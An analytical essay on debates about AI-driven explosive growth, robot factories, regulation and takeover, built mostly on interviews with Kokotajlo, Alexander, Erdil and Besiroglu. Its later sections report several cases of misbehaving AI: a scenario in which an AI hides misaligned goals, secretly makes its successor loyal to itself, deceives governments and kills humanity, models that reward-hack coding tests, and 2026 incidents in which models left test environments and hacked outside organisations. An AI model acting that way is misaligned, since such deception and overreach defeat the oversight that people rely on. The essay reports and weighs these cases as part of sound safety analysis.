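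Besiroglu said he and Erdil totally agreed that this happens, but that it doesn't by itself rule out any growth rate. Erdil wanted critics to name the slow industries, say what share of the economy they make up, and estimate how hard it is to do without more of their output. He also pointed out that people who lose their jobs to AI can move into work it can't do. Software engineers might take up physical work, which would pay much more than it does now.

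The table uses *GATE*'s way of combining tasks to calculate the most that total labour could rise if AI did an unlimited amount of some work and none of the rest. An elasticity near 0 is the worst case, in which extra output from one task is useless without more of all the others.

| Share of work AI can do | Elasticity near 0, nobody changes jobs | Elasticity near 0, people move to the remaining work | Elasticity 0.5, people move to the remaining work |
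|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Erdil was right that job changes make a big difference, and that one small, hard-to-automate industry can't stop growth if people can move into it. But to transform the economy, the gain also has to arrive quickly. In the 90% row with the worst bottlenecks, output rises about eightfold if capital grows as fast as labour. Spread over ten years, that adds 23% a year to growth, but over thirty years it adds only 7%.

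The top row is evidence against explosive growth from remote workers alone. If AI did half of all work, and capital kept up, output would rise 1.9 times in the worst case and 3.5 times with an elasticity of 0.5. Over ten years, that would add 6% or 13% a year, which would be extraordinary but well short of 30%. Explosive growth probably also requires robots, or much weaker bottlenecks.

### O-rings

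Patel also brought up O-ring production, in which one bad part can ruin everything. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Besiroglu found the objection funny, because economists' O-ring model multiplies the inputs together, which implies less severe bottlenecks than he expected. If output is the product of ten inputs and one stays fixed, doubling any of the others still doubles output, so the fixed input doesn't cap output.

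Patel replied that a person working in a company designed by AIs might contribute nothing or even get in the way, and that multiplying by zero would leave nothing. Besiroglu asked why the company would keep a human in the loop.

His first answer works for quantities, but the shuttle's problem was quality. If nine parts work perfectly and the tenth fails on half of all launches, half of all launches fail. The other nine can't make up for it, because no part can work more than 100% of the time. His second answer is better, as long as companies are free to remove people, which they may not be where the law requires a human doctor or judge.

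### Demand, haircuts and clean water

Patel wondered who would consume all the output if the economy grew a hundredfold in a decade or so. Besiroglu said that average output is about $10,000 a year per person and some people happily spend millions, so most of the world could consume far more of what already exists. He expected new products to matter even more. After the Industrial Revolution, people bought kinds of transport, medicine and entertainment that had not existed before, as well as more crops and farmhouses.

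People want many more goods and services, but they need money to buy them. Erdil expected wages to rise at first, because AI would take over part of a job and make the rest more valuable, and eventually to fall as AI competed with workers. By then, he thought, people would own enormous amounts of capital, and even those who owned none would be much better off than today. He didn't explain how people without capital would get their share. That question matters more for who benefits than for growth, since owners could spend their income on more chips and factories.

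Erdil was impatient with economists who asked how much better a haircut or a restaurant meal could get. He said they were objecting to a high level of output, when his claim was about how fast output could grow. At 30% a year, an economy grows almost fourteenfold in ten years. At 3% a year, the same growth takes 89 years, and few economists would call it impossible.

He has a point, but speed can create its own problems, because an economy that takes 89 years has time to replace its buildings, train several generations of workers and find substitutes for whatever runs short. Patel asked whether companies would also need time to find out what AI products were good for. Erdil thought a true drop-in worker would avoid most of this delay, because companies already know how to take on new staff, who need perhaps six months to become productive even in a difficult job. That depends on AI being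 able to do the whole job. Otherwise companies have to reorganise around it, as they do now.

Cowen's most concrete objection was that much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although supplying it doesn't take genius. Besiroglu agreed, and considered it an argument against people who expect a datacentre full of geniuses to transform the world. Patel then asked why the rest of the world would be any better at using what AI made possible. Erdil replied that some places would be slow and others fast, as in the Industrial Revolution, which Britain and the Netherlands led before other countries caught up. He thought the United States could grow explosively even if nobody else adopted AI.

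### Regulation

Erdil considered regulation the strongest objection. Countries that restricted AI would fall behind those that didn't in wealth and military power, which gives every government a reason to allow it. But he told Patel that the world can be surprisingly good at agreeing to leave a technology alone, as it was with human cloning. He thought this was less likely for AI, which is worth far more and breaks fewer taboos. Still, he said it was not unreasonable to give a 10% to 20% chance that global rules would slow AI enough to prevent explosive growth.

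He thought people exaggerate the danger because they are thinking of housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where looser rules would bring much smaller gains. Besiroglu expected many Americans to support automation because their homes or retirement savings would rise enormously in value. Both arguments are reasonable, but a voter may care more about losing a job next year than about a larger pension later.

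Rules could also affect growth without being global or banning AI. If every large country reserved a tenth of all work for people, the economy would be in the 90% row of the table above. Growth could still be very fast, but in the worst case it would stop after an eightfold rise in output. Patel also suggested that the United States might put an embargo on a fast-growing United Arab Emirates, and Besiroglu conceded that this could plausibly prevent explosive growth there.

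Some of the pressure to slow down has come from inside the industry. Gizmodo reported in 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Time it was "a good time to slow down". He meant slowing the development of new models after a series of safety problems, not restricting the use of AI in the economy.

### The same argument used twice

Erdil and Besiroglu cited bottlenecks as a reason to reject a software-only singularity, but told economists that bottlenecks wouldn't stop explosive growth, and saw no contradiction between the two positions. An economy can't get many more chips within months, but over decades it can build more of nearly everything, so a shortage that would severely slow research for a year may have little effect on growth over twenty years.

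Erdil and Besiroglu's logic holds up, but they were stricter with their critics than with themselves. They asked economists to name a bottleneck, measure it and give an elasticity. For AI research they could name chips, but Besiroglu had told Patel that the data on how badly this bottleneck limits progress was "really quite poor". Their answer on O-rings has the same weakness. If multiplying inputs together does little to limit economic growth, it should do fairly little to limit research too. A thousand times as many researchers on the same chips would then speed up research about 32 times. The pair can rule out a fast takeoff only if chips limit research more than any input limits output in the O-ring model, which may be true but has not been shown.

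Explosive growth also needs many slow things to speed up together. Supplies of electricity, copper and factory space would have to double in less than three years, along with output, unless the economy used them more efficiently. The pair could well be right that enough AI workers and robots would make this possible. But it's odd to be confident about that while dismissing a software explosion, which needs far fewer things to go right.

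### Research first or the economy first

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain automates its own research before AI has changed most other jobs. As Patel put the argument to the pair, a company only has to automate the work needed to build a smarter AI, which can then automate the rest of remote work.

Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI that can do human work and the transformation of the economy to arrive together. Companies would put AI to work throughout the economy, and its users would supply money for chips and data for training, most of which an AI kept inside a laboratory would lack. Erdil pointed out that ChatGPT already sometimes shows people two answers and asks which is better.

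So far, AI has changed research at the leading companies more than it has changed the economy. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but nobody has found anything like a doubling of economic growth, which looks more like Kokotajlo's order of events. But customers are also paying for a good part of the progress, as Erdil expected. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. The company expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. No company could make commitments that large without a large income or investors who expect one.

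### Besiroglu's revenue test

When Patel asked what would change their minds about AGI, Besiroglu mentioned OpenAI's revenue. He gave the company perhaps a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion and said that wouldn't greatly change his view, but something like $500 billion would. He didn't set a deadline, though Patel had asked about the next few years.

Patel thought $100 billion in AI revenue should carry more weight as evidence that AI would transform the economy. He argued that AlphaZero was never going to earn that much, and that if people pay $100 billion for a system, it must be helping them achieve something. Erdil answered that people pay trillions of dollars for oil, but that doesn't mean oil is about to transform the economy.

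OpenAI is now about halfway to the lower figure. Its revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Gizmodo. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that revenue grew by 50% in the third quarter, which makes about $10 billion. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, put annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected.

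Anthropic has grown much faster. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, reported that its third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, and more than it earned in the first half of 2026. By the end of October, its annualised revenue was $81 billion. Anthropic may soon reach the figure that Besiroglu thought OpenAI had a 40% chance of reaching, and his reasoning should apply to any AI company.

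These annualised figures are less reliable than they look. Companies convert a short period's sales into a yearly rate, and their methods differ. Landymore explained that OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products. If customers cut back, the company will not earn that amount.

Together, the two companies have annualised revenue of about $131 billion, or roughly 0.1% of world output. Revenue can understate what AI adds, since customers presumably get more out of it than they pay. If they gained five dollars for every dollar they spent, AI from these two companies would have raised world output by about 0.6% in total, which would be hard to spot among ordinary fluctuations in productivity. The lack of an obvious boom is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth later.

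The growth rate is more informative, but it doesn't give a single date. Anthropic's revenue would pass $500 billion in the summer of 2027 if it kept growing twelvefold a year, or in the middle of 2029 if it only doubled each year. Twelvefold growth already looks unlikely to last. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported slower growth and a return to an operating loss. But even doubling each year would meet Besiroglu's test more than ten years before he expected AI to be able to do every remote job.

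## Robot factories, AI takeover and planning ahead

An AI in a datacentre depends on people to make its chips and run its power stations, however clever it becomes. Kokotajlo told Patel that this was why robots mattered so much in *AI 2027*. An AI with goals of its own would have to keep people's cooperation by hiding those goals until robots could do the same work.

### A million robots a month

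In the scenario, new factories are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028, about a year after superintelligence arrives. Alexander had argued with Kokotajlo about whether this was possible, and he went through the estimate for Patel.

Alexander argued that a company with superintelligence could buy car plants and convert them, since in April 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American carmakers combined, excluding Tesla. The fastest conversion he and Kokotajlo could find was in the Second World War, when American car companies took about three years to go from the first decision to producing a bomber an hour. Alexander thought AI could do it in one year because the wartime effort had been "kind of a comedy of errors", AIs would be good at logistics, and a government in an arms race with China would remove obstacles.

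Alexander said Tesla made about a quarter as many cars. It actually built about 1.8 million in 2024, or 150,000 a month, so a million robots a month would be almost seven times its car output. But robots are much lighter than cars. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the output of Tesla's Shanghai plant at 750,000 cars a year, weighing about two tons each. If a robot weighs 70 kilograms, a year's output of robots would weigh a little over half as much as that plant's cars.

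Parts would be a bigger problem than metal. A humanoid robot with 30 powered joints needs 30 sets of motors and gears, so making a million robots a month would take 30 million sets a month. Car plants mostly assemble parts from suppliers, so buying the plants wouldn't provide those motors. Alexander expected costs to fall quickly through Wright's law, the observation that each doubling of total production tends to cut the cost per unit by a fixed percentage. If the cut is 20%, going from ten thousand robots to ten million lowers the cost per robot by almost 90%. A large robot industry would then be affordable, but it would still need new motor factories.

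### The bomber plant

Alexander's figure of three years is about right. Ford planned its Willow Run plant in Michigan in early 1941, and the plant reached a bomber an hour in 1944. But Ford built it on farmland rather than converting a car factory, and Alexander later mentioned a giant wartime factory built in the middle of nowhere at the same time as its workers' houses. The example is better evidence about building new factories than about converting old ones.

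Conversions could start faster. General Motors began converting East Coast car plants to make naval aircraft in January 1942 and had a fighter flying by about the end of August, though mass production took longer.

Both companies were also copying aircraft that other firms had already designed and flown. Nobody in 2025 had a robot that could replace a factory worker, so the wartime timeline doesn't include the time needed to design one. Kokotajlo was optimistic about this because several companies were already making humanoid robots, and he expected better and cheaper ones by 2027.

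The threefold speed-up is a guess. The scenario's appendix on robots instead has the conversion going five times faster than in the war, which cuts three years to about seven months. This fits the story, where special economic zones for AI-run factories appear around the middle of 2028. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other very good industrialists, people can't be close to the limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. That would make it at least four times as fast as the other industrialists, and he guessed five. He admitted that he had no data on how much people differ in this ability.

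His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that lobbying and regulation would slow things down. Kokotajlo replied that the wartime record already includes such delays, because people had to overcome them then too. But they overcame them with wartime powers, which the American government used in 1942 to stop the production of civilian cars. Kokotajlo expected similar urgency because a country without a robot army would lose wars to a country with one. Erdil was less sure. He told Patel that the missiles China had in 1990 might still deter an attack today, so a one-year lead in AI might not make anyone confident enough to start a war. If governments agreed, they would have less reason to hand their car industries to an AI.

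### Trial and error

Patel was more sceptical that the scenario's AIs, after building robots, would quickly invent things as exotic as nanobots. He thought inventors mostly tried things without knowing why they worked. The steam engine came before the theory of thermodynamics, and deep learning had to wait for chips that companies developed for video games. He imagined asking a million superintelligences in the 1960s to cure cancer. If the cure depended on simulating a whole cell, they would first have to go through 40 years of progress in chipmaking.

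Alexander answered that there might be several ways to cure cancer, and that the AIs would look for the one with the fewest obstacles. He gave China's growth after Deng Xiaoping and the rise of SpaceX as examples of progress much faster than anyone would have predicted. Patel thought both supported his own view. He said that China could copy Western technology, whereas AIs "cannot just copy nanobots from aliens", and that SpaceX needed two decades of strange failures to get from a small rocket to a very large one.

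Patel was right about the examples, but Kokotajlo had a better reply. He agreed that AIs would need a lot of real-world experience, and had rejected faster scenarios in which they design nanotechnology by thought alone. He expected them to get that experience sooner because there would be about a million of them, thinking 50 or 100 times as fast as people and learning more from each experiment. He considered learning more from each experiment the most important of these advantages, and it has to be, because thinking faster doesn't shorten a drug trial.

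Alexander added that better simulations would replace many physical tests. If people now do half their development by simulation and half by testing, he could imagine AIs doing 90% by simulation and 10% by testing. That would cut physical testing to a fifth for the same amount of development. This fivefold gain is about the gain assumed for factories in the scenario, but it depends on accurate simulations, and engineers usually need physical tests to check their accuracy.

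### One year or ten

Kokotajlo then asked Patel to set nanobots aside. He found it "totally plausible" that they would take far longer than in the story, and said even a 100-year wait would not matter because nothing important in the scenario depended on them. He thought the important date was when the robot economy could keep going if every human died. He asked Patel to assume that superintelligence arrived in early 2028 and that the American president was keen to use it.

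Patel said he would need to work through the numbers, but guessed 2040. Kokotajlo described this as ten years, compared with his own estimate of one year, though Patel's figure is really twelve. He told Patel that they agreed on the core model, in which AIs learn by building things throughout the economy, and disagreed only about how fast this would happen.

However, an economy that produces a million robots a month isn't yet self-sufficient. The table shows how long it would take to build various numbers of robots, starting with none at the end of 2028 and producing a million in the first month.

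| Robots needed | If output doubles every year | If output doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million, about as many as America's manufacturing workers | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
| 100 million | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 875 million, enough to match the world's workforce by working day and night | 5.7 years | 3.3 years |

Nobody knows how many robots AIs would need to be self-sufficient. The top row looks too low, because making advanced chips depends on suppliers in many countries. The bottom row is probably too high, since AIs have no use for restaurants or schools. The middle row gives late 2030 or late 2031, three or four years after superintelligence. So even someone who accepts Alexander's production figure could reasonably expect self-sufficiency to take longer than Kokotajlo did, though much less time than Patel did.

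The doubling times are uncertain too. Kokotajlo and colleagues argued that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in under a year, because a modern car factory takes less than a year to produce its own weight in cars. But most of that weight arrives as steel and finished parts, and a car factory can't make its own presses. An economy that copies itself has to copy the mines, steelworks and toolmakers as well. Kokotajlo and colleagues also noted that some plants and insects double in weeks and algae in hours, which shows that very fast doubling is physically possible but is little help in judging how soon anyone could build machines that do it.

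### A factory city in the desert

Two weeks later Patel described a similar scenario to Erdil and Besiroglu, in which AIs go to the desert and build a version of Shenzhen, the Chinese manufacturing city, full of robot factories making more robot factories. He asked whether this city would grow enormously fast while the rest of the economy stayed the same, or whether McDonald's would also grow 30% a year.

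Erdil agreed that a robot city "looks much more plausible than a software-only singularity", because its hardware would grow along with its software. But he thought it would be an inefficient way to grow. Chipmakers need materials from all over the world, and AI companies rely on data produced across the whole economy. He said the smallest economy able to drive its own rapid growth could be much smaller than the world economy, though probably larger than one city. In his view, people imagine a separate AI zone because they overestimate how far regulation will keep AI out of everywhere else.

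The scenario is closer to this than Erdil supposed. Its economic zones trade with the human economy, so they grow faster than they could alone. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the AIs would start by paying millions of people to work for them. A superintelligence could watch through an unskilled builder's phone and explain where each part goes.

The two pairs therefore agreed that AI would develop within the existing economy, and Erdil expected it to eventually drive most of that economy. The important difference is how soon AIs could do without people. Patel relayed Kokotajlo's question of when AIs would have more physical power than humans.

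### How the scenario's AIs take over

In mid-2027 OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to carry on. The AI secretly designs its successor to be loyal to it instead of the company.

The successor gains power mostly by being useful. It gives officials better advice than any person could. It also convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI convinces Beijing of the same about the United States. The two AIs then arrange a peace deal under which a single new AI, supposedly loyal to both countries, replaces them. People live in luxury on a basic income while robot factories spread. In mid-2030 the AI decides that the remaining humans are in its way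 and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and the company manages to build AI it can trust. Kokotajlo and his colleagues stress that this ending isn't a recommendation, and he later said it shows humanity getting quite lucky.

Kokotajlo told Patel that he put the chance of catastrophe at about 70%, and Alexander said about 20%. Neither number came from a calculation, and they may not cover the same outcomes. Alexander's excludes dictatorship by a small group, so the other 80% includes many futures he would hate. Kokotajlo based his partly on the danger that whoever controlled the AIs would refuse to share power. If his 70% includes that outcome, the two estimates are closer than they appear.

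They did disagree about how well training would work. Alexander said that companies reward AI for completing tasks, which also rewards any cheating they fail to notice, and then spend a much smaller part of the training telling it not to lie or cheat. In the scenario, the AI learns to want success and to hide its methods. Alexander compared it to a startup founder who follows regulations to stay out of jail but doesn't care about them. But he wasn't convinced this would happen. He said the two kinds of training might combine well enough, or AI might help solve the problem before people lost control of it.

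Kokotajlo thought too many things had to go right. The United States would have to slow down enough to make its AI safe, but not so much that China overtook it, and the people in charge would then have to give up some of their power.

### Whether AIs would want to

Erdil conceded to Patel that if AIs ran most of the economy and coordinated to take over, they "could probably do it", but he doubted that they would try. He compared them to the United States, which could easily invade Guatemala but has little to gain. He argued that AIs already earning almost all the world's income would gain little from taking the rest, and would damage the rules and norms that helped everyone, including the AIs, cooperate.

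He was right that the gain would be small. If AIs had 99% of an economy that doubled every year, taking the last 1% would put them about five days ahead. But the AIs might lose even less by attacking. The AI in the scenario kills people over a minor inconvenience because it expects almost no resistance. People would be safe only if the AIs had more to lose than to gain by attacking them, or if the AIs cared what happened to them.

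Drawing on research about the causes of war, Besiroglu said that conflicting goals aren't enough to start one. Usually something else has to go wrong too, such as each side misjudging the other's strength or refusing to bargain over sacred ground, because otherwise both do better by negotiating. Patel answered that this was an argument against expecting war, but not against expecting a takeover, because a hopelessly outmatched side may simply accept bad terms. The settlement after the Opium Wars may have been better for China than fighting on, but it was worse than never having dealt with Britain.

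Besiroglu considered a peaceful transfer of power much less worrying than a violent one, and thought people might be far better off in the larger economy that accompanied it. Erdil said he would be surprised if biological humans were still making every important decision in a million years, with or without AI. Kokotajlo worried about whether anyone would survive the next few years.

### The conquistadors

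Patel had also asked Kokotajlo and Alexander why a million AIs would unite against humanity, when the workers of the world mostly hadn't united as Marxists expected. Alexander replied that groups do turn on each other when one is far stronger and it's obvious who belongs to which. Kokotajlo said the AIs would mostly be copies of one another, and then argued that they might not need to be united.

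His example was the Spanish in the Americas, who conquered both Mexico and Peru despite fighting among themselves. Hernán Cortés had to break off his campaign in Mexico to fight a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's men fought a civil war outside the Inca capital.

Smallpox also helped the Spanish, and in Mexico they had tens of thousands of local allies who hated the Aztecs. That makes the conquest a less clear example of a few advanced outsiders beating everyone else. It isn't very reassuring, though, because AIs could also look for human allies, and in the scenario they find plenty.

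The comparison is good evidence that a divided group can take over, but not that AIs would want to, since the conquistadors had crossed an ocean looking for gold and land. Patel's other example, the East India Company, bears more directly on Erdil's argument. The company traded in India for about a century and a half before it began to rule there, so profiting as part of an economy didn't stop it from seizing power once it could.

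Erdil said his strongest reason for doubt was how AIs actually behaved. Both interviews touched on an OpenAI paper in which models doing coding tasks wrote in their reasoning that they would "hack" the test instead of solving the problem. Kokotajlo saw this as part of the growing evidence that AIs sometimes knowingly do what people don't want. Erdil compared the models to students who find the answer key on the back of an exam.

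The incidents of 2026 were more serious. The host of a Lawfare podcast told Kokotajlo that in July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments and hacked outside organisations. Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

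These cases are hard to reconcile with Erdil's confidence in current models, and they fit Alexander's account of what happens when training rewards success above all. But the models were using bad means to finish tasks that people had set them. None of Anthropic's four cases shows anything like the AI in the scenario, which has a long-term plan of its own and conceals it for years.

### Forecasting air raids

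Erdil distrusted detailed plans for any of this. He told Patel that before the Second World War, the British government expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties in the first two or three weeks. Britain had fewer than that in six years.

The figures support him. In a well-known 1937 estimate, officials predicted that a 60-day German attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. That is 30,000 casualties a day, or 630,000 in three weeks. In the whole war, bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians, a tenth of the forecast, and put about 86,000 in hospital. Erdil called the error roughly two orders of magnitude, which is fair for daily rates but not for total deaths. Even during the Blitz, when about 43,000 people died in eight months, daily deaths were about 55 times lower than forecast.

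He gave several practical reasons for the mistake. Defenders shot down too many aircraft by day, bombers missed their targets at night, and people on the ground put out more fires than planners had expected.

Patel objected that one night of firebombing killed 84,000 people in Tokyo. That is more than bombing killed in Britain during the entire war, so the planners were less wrong about what bombing could eventually do than about what Germany could do in 1939. Their forecast also had some use, because it led Britain to build shelters and to move about 1.5 million people out of its cities in September 1939, a year before the Blitz. But fear of bombing also made the government more willing to give in to Hitler.

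Erdil concluded that good institutions and the ability to adapt were worth more than a specific plan, because people would learn so much during the transition that today's plans would be obsolete. He also doubted that anyone could steer the distant future. Patel pointed to the British abolitionists, whose moral argument changed the world. Erdil answered that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure, and thought economic change had made slavery inefficient. Patel replied that slavery had flourished in Rome because the Roman economy was so developed. If Patel was right, economic development alone doesn't end slavery, and the abolitionists' campaign may have mattered a great deal.

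### Transparency and Plan A

In the first interview, Kokotajlo made few policy recommendations, but he argued for openness. He used to favour secrecy, so that a responsible company could build a lead and then use it to work on safety. By 2025 he no longer trusted companies to do this. He wanted them to tell the public when AI took over their research and to publish the goals they gave their models. Otherwise, about ten alignment experts inside one company might have to make superintelligence safe by themselves. He preferred to have 100 to 500 experts working on the problem across companies and nonprofits and sharing their results. Alexander liked legal protection for whistleblowers, but suspected that companies would publish a cleaned-up version of their safety arguments.

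All of this would be useful whether AGI came in 2027 or 2045, so it doesn't depend on an accurate forecast. It would also help people adapt, as Erdil wanted.

Kokotajlo's later proposal is much more specific. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that all new AI training would take place in datacentres with inspectors from several countries, and the companies would publish everything they did there. Other datacentres would serve customers in private, as they do now. Publishing the research would help companies in more countries catch up, so that no single government or company controlled all the best AI.

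One danger of the plan is that chips would pile up during the delay, so the race to superintelligence would resume with far more of them if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo guessed that research goes about three times faster with ten times as much compute, and ten times faster with a hundred times as much. (Researchers in the informal polls behind AI 2027 had expected a tenfold increase to help much less, so he had moved towards Erdil and Besiroglu's view of how much compute matters.) Countries would therefore build the new datacentres so that rivals could destroy them if the agreement broke down.

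The politics are the weakest part of the plan. A reader's comment under the announcement objected that the plan assumes politicians will see AI as inseparable from rivalry with China, and that it never considers the American government taking over the AI companies. Kokotajlo conceded to Lawfare that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China, and said he now thought serious regulation at home would probably have to come first. Alexander isn't among the six authors listed in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, but he promoted the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he called it a wish list.

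Besiroglu had told Patel that it was "somewhat futile to do a lot of wargaming" about AI. Kokotajlo's team had done a great deal of it, with about ten people at a time playing presidents, company bosses, the public and the AIs. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in most games the leaders wanted a deal but couldn't trust each other to keep it, which is why he wants more research into devices that could show what a rival's chips are doing. A game among ten people can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but the team found a practical problem that people can start working on now. A way to check agreements would be useful even if every other detail of Plan A turned out wrong.

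### The cost of waiting

Mechanize's founders want to automate work as fast as possible, which is the reverse of Plan A's aim. Patel asked them why speed mattered if it might make the transition more dangerous. Erdil thought it was unclear whether going faster or slower was safer. He argued that alignment research needs large models, and that researchers limited to the computing power of 2016 would have discovered almost nothing that is useful today. Since he saw no clear effect on safety, he preferred to have the benefits sooner.

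He estimated that each year of delay might mean 100 to 200 million people died who could have lived. At $10 million per life, a value rich countries sometimes use, that comes to at least a quadrillion dollars, about ten times the world's yearly output. But only about 60 million people die each year from all causes, so his estimate of deaths is too high even if AI could prevent every death at once.

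A person can oppose speeding up AI without caring a lot about the long-run future, although Erdil said otherwise. Suppose a year's delay leads to 60 million deaths. With just over eight billion people alive, the delay still saves more of them than it kills if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. With Erdil's own figures, the threshold is between 1 and 2.5 points. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near 70% and thinks delay would help should therefore want to wait, even if they care only about people alive today. They would have no such reason to wait if they thought delay did nothing for safety, so the dispute is mainly over whether slowing down works. Plan A's delay also differs from the pause Erdil criticised, because AI research continues and the stock of chips keeps growing.

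### The power of reason

Besiroglu thought many of these disagreements stemmed from a single question, "what is the power of reason?" He and Erdil believed that people learn most of what they know from contact with the world, and that thinking alone doesn't get very far. So they argued that AI would need experiments and widespread use before it could transform technology, and that forecasters' plans for events nobody has seen would probably look silly later.

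This connects Erdil's doubts about an intelligence explosion with his story about air raids, and Kokotajlo's faith in research taste with his willingness to write a month-by-month account of the future. Kokotajlo told Patel that learning by doing is itself a skill, and that a mind that needs "less doing to achieve the same amount of learning" would have a huge advantage, but he didn't claim that AIs could do without experience. Measurement could therefore answer part of the question. Researchers could, for example, test how many experiments an AI needs to master an unfamiliar machine and compare that with how many a good engineer needs.

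Besiroglu's diagnosis explains the dispute over takeover less well, because an AI that reasons very well might not want power, while one that learns slowly from experience could still want it and wait for a chance to take it.
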